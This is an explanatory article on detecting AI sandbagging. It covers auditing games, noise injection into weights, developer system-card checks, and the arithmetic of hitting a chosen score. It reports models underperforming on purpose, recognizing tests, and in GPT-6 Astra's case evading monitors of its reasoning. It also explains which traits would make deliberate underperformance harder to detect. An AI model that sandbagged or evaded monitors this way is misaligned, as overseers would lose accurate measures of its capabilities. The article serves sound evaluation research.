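Someone who only needs to know how dangerous a model is could stop there. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection still matters, because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It also notes that outside testers often lack the access needed to train a model. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no correct answer to train on.

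Training on a different task is a partial substitute. Training on one science example raised Cedar's score on the hacking challenges by 17 points, because Cedar was hiding many abilities at once. It didn't help with a model like Oak, which was hiding only certain abilities. Anti-refusal training didn't improve either model and made both worse on most tests.

Taylor and colleagues don't claim that their results give reliable detection rates, since they had only ten models and one blue team. They had also directly trained the two models in the final game to underperform, so neither had to reason about when to fail. If a model did have to reason about this, its written reasoning might show that it was failing on purpose, or the model might resist training better than Cedar and Oak did. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026)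 argues that the hidden knowledge in earlier model organisms was so easy to elicit that success with them proves little about a method.

### Breaking the model a little

Training on correct answers requires someone to supply them. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed a method that needs only a test with known answers. They add small random numbers to the model's weights, the values it learned in training. This should make an honest model worse. But if whatever makes a model underperform is more fragile than the ability it hides, the right amount of damage may disable the first and spare the second. The measure is the improvement ratio:

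best score with noise / score without noise

For each model and test, the researchers tried about 100 strengths of noise with five random patterns at each strength. When they had instructed the models to underperform, the ratios ranged from about 1.2 to 10.3. When they had asked for correct answers, the ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14. (The ratio of 10.3 sounds more impressive than it is, since it is possible only if the original score was below 10%.)

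In the most realistic case, nobody told the model to underperform. Mistral Large's instructions encouraged it to do its best, but it found a developer's note saying it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well on a math test. It then solved 20 of 30 grade-school problems, and in its reasoning it often explained that it was answering wrongly to stay below the threshold. Two noisy versions solved all 30 and didn't mention the note's incentives.

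The researchers looked for the best result among about 500 noisy versions, so some improvement by luck was likely. But luck can't plausibly explain a perfect score. If each answer had a two-thirds chance of being right, the chance of getting all 30 right would be (2/3)³⁰, or about 1 in 190,000, and 500 tries would produce a perfect score less than 1% of the time.

The method worked less well on the models from the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of it after the final game and found an average improvement ratio of 1.09 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they were performing well. The difference was statistically significant, but the ratios varied too much between tasks for a tester to tell from any one result whether a model was sandbagging. Noise also improved Cedar's performance when it had its password and was no longer holding back.

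One possible reason is that noise disrupts an instruction in the prompt more easily than a habit from training. In Taylor and colleagues' own tests, models that had been told to sandbag typically doubled their scores with noise added. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the scores of two password-locked models tested by Tice and colleagues rose about threefold and fivefold. The sandbagging in the auditing game's models may just have been harder to disrupt. Those models also faced harder tests, and noise might damage the skills needed for programming or hacking as quickly as it damages whatever hides them.

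### What developers have found in current models

Developers now look for sandbagging in the models they release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes what the company calls a lightweight check of 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. Of these, 500 came from tests on chemical and biological weapons, 200 on cybersecurity and 150 on AI research. An AI grader looked for signs of sandbagging or general strangeness and flagged 18 of the transcripts.

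In 16 of the 18 transcripts, the model found a way to score more points but decided not to use it because that would have been gaming the test. This lowers the score on purpose, but it doesn't hide the ability the test was meant to measure. If anything, it makes the result more accurate, unlike the cheating that made GPT-5.6 Sol so hard to measure. In another transcript, the model left known limitations of its work out of its final answer, and in the last, it used a different method from the one it had just described. Anthropic concluded that it generally saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

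If the grader would have caught every case of sandbagging, finding none in 850 transcripts would put a 95% upper bound of about 0.35% on the rate, or about 2% for the 150 AI research transcripts alone. But the auditing game gives a reason to doubt the grader, because investigators with much more time read Cedar's transcripts and found nothing suspicious. The check is therefore much stronger evidence against clumsy sandbagging by Opus 5 than against sandbagging of any kind.

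To sandbag, a model would also have to recognize a test, and Opus 5 is good at that when asked. In an AI Security Institute experiment for the same system card, it distinguished real usage data from synthetic imitations 95% of the time, compared with 72% for the older Claude Opus 4.7. In one evaluation, it mentioned without being asked that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of runs. The Institute warns that a model might recognize a test and act on this without mentioning it.

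In adversarial tests, OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, and it underperformed on evaluations without alerting the monitors that read its written reasoning. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag undetected, not that it tends to, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's findings about Opus 5. But a clean report from such a monitor is weaker evidence that Astra isn't holding back than it would be for a model that couldn't evade the monitor.

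OpenAI's system card also says that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text, and it suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

### Hitting a chosen score

A model that fails everything would attract attention, so a sandbagging model might aim for a believable score instead. To do that, it needs to know what it can do. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions but believes it can solve 90, including those 60. It wants to score 50, so it tries 50 of the 90 and deliberately fails the rest. If it picks the 50 at random, only two thirds of them will be questions it can solve, and it will score about 33:

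expected score = target × (questions it can solve / questions it believes it can solve)

= 50 × 60/90 ≈ 33

An overconfident model would therefore tend to score below its target, and a tester might notice that it did worse than much weaker models. *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* estimated the size of this effect for 15 GPT, Llama and Claude models, none of which actually sandbagged. The researchers combined each model's forecasts on the BigCodeBench programming problems with its real results to calculate what it would have scored if it had aimed to match GPT-4.1.

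In the simulation, an alarm was assumed to go off if a model did worse than Llama Scout, the weakest model at programming in the group. Every simulated model scored well below that level, whether it could see the whole test in advance or only one question at a time. Claude Opus 4, for example, would have scored significantly lower than GPT-4o mini.

This works only if the test includes questions the model can't solve. A model that can solve all 100 questions, and believes it can, will score 50 by trying 50. The post therefore recommends including extremely difficult questions in any test used to decide whether to restrict a model.

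The example also assumes that the model can't tell which of its 90 questions it is more likely to get wrong. If the 50 it was most confident about were all among the 60 it could solve, it would hit its target despite its overconfidence. Better discrimination would therefore make sandbagging harder to detect. Better calibration would too. If the model believed it could solve 66 questions instead of 90, it would score about 45 even if it chose among them at random, and probably nobody would notice a shortfall of five points.

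Real models differ about as much as these examples do. Applying the same rough arithmetic to their forecasts and success rates on the easier set of terminal tasks suggests that Qwen3.5-9B would score about 26 if it aimed for 50, and GLM-5.2 about 42. In the post's tests, each model had a target of 70% of its true score. Newer and more capable Claude models came closer to the target than older ones, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

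Models might also learn to correct for their overconfidence without getting any better at judging individual questions. Research showing that models are overconfident will probably end up in their training data, and a model that sees its earlier results during a test could adjust its forecasts to match. The post therefore suggests that tests used for regulation should give the model as little of this information as possible. But a person who already had the model's record could still adjust the forecasts for it, and the post expects sandbagging with human help to be very difficult to detect.

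The argument doesn't cover every kind of sandbagging, either. Cedar had learned to answer as a weaker model would, so its low scores were believable even though it never had to estimate how many questions it could solve. A tester who looked only for scores that were too low would have missed the sandbagging.
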